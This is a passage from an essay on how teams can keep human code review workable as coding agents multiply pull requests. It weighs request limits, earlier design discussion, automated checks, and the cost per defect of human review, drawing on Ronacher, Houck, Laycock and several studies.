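Ronacher compares a growing review queue to an overflowing bathtub, which a bigger tub won't fix. When requests arrive faster than people can handle them, the system can keep working only if the flow slows or some requests are dropped. Pi, a coding-agent project, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors, and it pauses outside contributions during "vacations".

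Limiting requests can work very well in the queue model. A team that cuts arrivals from 9.5 a day to eight turns away 16% of its requests, and the rest get through in a quarter of the time. The team also chooses which requests to refuse. In an overloaded queue, it may lose just as many, but which ones it loses will depend on whose authors give up first.

Refusing requests also turns away some good work. A newcomer can't build a record of good contributions if the project closes every request from people without one. A blanket refusal is also awkward inside a company, since the author may be a colleague whose manager wants the feature soon.

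A company could instead let each developer have only two or three requests open at a time. The developer's agents would sometimes sit idle, but that costs much less than a reviewer's time, and the limit would give the developer a reason to check the code before submitting it. Developers might put more code into each request, though. A limit on total lines or estimated review hours would be harder to get around.

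Ronacher isn't sure that limits can last. If agents keep getting faster, customers' complaints might go straight to an agent that writes a fix and another that checks it, leaving people to "rubber stamp in the morning". Ronacher compares this with the textile industry, where responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which replaced it. Software companies might one day take responsibility for defects in the same way, although Ronacher doesn't see how. The comparison works better for a broken button than for the online shop's leaked card numbers, which the shop can't replace.

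### Deciding before the agent starts

In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck warns companies against automating code review before they understand what else it does for them. Many of the problems with review are older than AI. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of 911 developers said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. Houck wants teams to return to small, well-explained changes, protect time for reviewers, and use AI for routine checks so people can concentrate on judgment. The researchers behind Meta's RADAR acknowledge that teams may learn less from each other as automatic review expands.

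Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, replied to Houck in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* after the two disagreed on a conference panel. Laycock shares Houck's concern about lost knowledge but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to pass that knowledge on. A junior programmer learns more from working beside a senior one than from reading the finished code. A team that wants to compare designs should do so before an agent builds one of them. It can then turn its most important design rules into automatic tests, such as one that checks that the checkout never reads the customer database directly.

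People would still review some finished changes. Laycock's examples include fundamental changes to a system's design, code that crosses a sensitive security boundary, and anything the team isn't confident about.

Earlier discussion can save review time. In the case of the OCaml debugger, an hour of discussion with the maintainers might have shown that they didn't want the feature in that form, before anyone faced 65 hours of reading.

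Human judgment takes time even when it comes earlier in the work. Suppose a 40-hour task takes ten hours to review, so the limit under full review is four (40 divided by ten). If two people spend an hour each on the design and the team reviews one finished change in five, human time averages four hours per task (two for design and two for review), and the limit rises to ten. But if two people work with the agent for five hours, they spend ten hours between them, as much as a full review would take, before anyone reviews the result.

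An agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a good design. The shop's team could agree on exactly how Canadian tax should work, and the agent could still enter the wrong rate. That change wouldn't look like an exception. Laycock's approach therefore depends on tests and samples to catch ordinary mistakes in the four out of five changes that nobody reads.

Laycock and Houck disagree mainly about what should happen to changes that don't deserve a person's attention. Laycock thinks compulsory pull requests do little to help a team understand its system, and wants engineers "to understand systems, not diffs". Nobody seems to have compared teams that use the two approaches, so I don't think the evidence can show which is better. A team that stops reviewing most changes without setting aside time for design sessions would lose the benefits of review without gaining those of the sessions.

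### Should a person review every change?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that human review is already redundant. It holds that agents can meet every goal of review, including finding defects and sharing knowledge, at lower cost than people. It is most persuasive when it criticizes the arrangement many companies now have, in which agents write the code and a person must approve it. It argues that this gives an appearance of assurance while making reviewers the next bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests got silent approvals. If nobody read those changes, the company could drop the approvals and lose very little, and people would no longer assume that a colleague had checked the code.

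The claim that people no longer add anything is much weaker. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and the models Cuadron and Gupta tested did little better than guessing when asked to accept or reject agents' finished code. Newer models are probably better, but a company would want evidence of that on its own code before it stopped using human reviewers.

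Whether human review is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, 5% of changes still contain a defect after an AI has reviewed them, and a person finds 40% of those. The person then finds one defect per 50 changes, or one every 25 hours. Spending 25 hours is easily justified to prevent a leak of customers' card numbers, but not to fix a misaligned button. If agents improve until only 0.5% of changes still contain a defect after AI review, finding one takes 250 hours. The case for dropping human review of routine changes therefore gets stronger as agents improve, though a few kinds of change could justify review even at 250 hours per defect.

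Others want a person to approve every change. In research that Houck describes, developers wanted AI to find security problems and flag risky changes, but they didn't want it to merge code or take final accountability. One said, "I don't want AI to just act as a red-light / green-light." Ronacher reasons that a machine can't be accountable, so the people who are accountable have to be able to understand what it produces. Requiring approval for every change also means that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous, and a manager in a hurry can't argue for an exception.

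A company can require approval much more easily than it can make reviewers read the work. If 12 requests arrive each day and reviewers have time to read 10 properly, they must either let the backlog grow or cut the average review by at least a sixth. A company that insists on human review therefore also has to limit the number of requests or give its reviewers more time. If it does neither, it will probably end up with more silent approvals.

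Much of the disagreement about review is between people who work on different kinds of software. Osmani contrasts a side project that only a dozen people will ever run with a ten-year-old system that a company depends on, and complains that most advice comes from one side telling the other how to work. I find this distinction more convincing than any of the general rules. The side project's owner can reasonably skip review today, but a company that depends on its system can't.

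### Faster reviews and fewer reviews

Review keeps pace if the hours it needs grow no faster than the hours people have for it, and if reviewers still find about the same share of the defects. Pull requests at He and colleagues' company grew 3.1-fold in a little over a year, or doubled roughly every nine months. If a team's pull requests grew at that rate, halving the review time per change would offset only about nine months of growth. Better descriptions or a clearer layout can probably halve review time once, but they can't keep halving it.

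Better agents might let human review keep pace. An agent that wrote half as much code for the same feature would roughly halve the reading, and the 17-fold increase in lines suggests that much of the code could be cut. An agent that made fewer mistakes would send fewer requests back for another review, and in the earlier example those repeat reviews turned a manageable queue into an endless one. People can also stop checking anything they can define precisely enough for a program to check. Hiring more reviewers works too, but each one adds the same number of hours while agents' output multiplies.

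Several other things make review look faster without making it easier. Suppose a team used to review each change in about 24 hours. It now approves 60% of changes automatically within a minute, and the other 40% wait 48 hours for a person. The median time falls from a day to under a minute, although human review takes twice as long. The automatic approvals may be sensible, but the median doesn't show whether reviewers are keeping up.

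Review times can also improve because authors take on more of the checking. If authors spend 30 extra minutes checking their agents' code and reviewers save 20, the team spends 10 more minutes overall. This could still be worthwhile if the authors find more mistakes.

The share of changes that get a human review depends on who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* examined public GitHub projects and found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for people's pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had run the agent. The corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer,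 and less if not. The paper also cites a study with the opposite trend, in which reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time.

Every few months, a team can test its reviewers by planting known defects in some changes and recording the total time authors and reviewers spend on each change. The team removes the defects before merging. If the time per change falls and reviewers still find as many defects, they have become faster. If the time falls but they find fewer, they are probably just reading less. With 20 planted defects, a drop from 12 found to nine could easily be chance, so a small team would need several rounds to tell.
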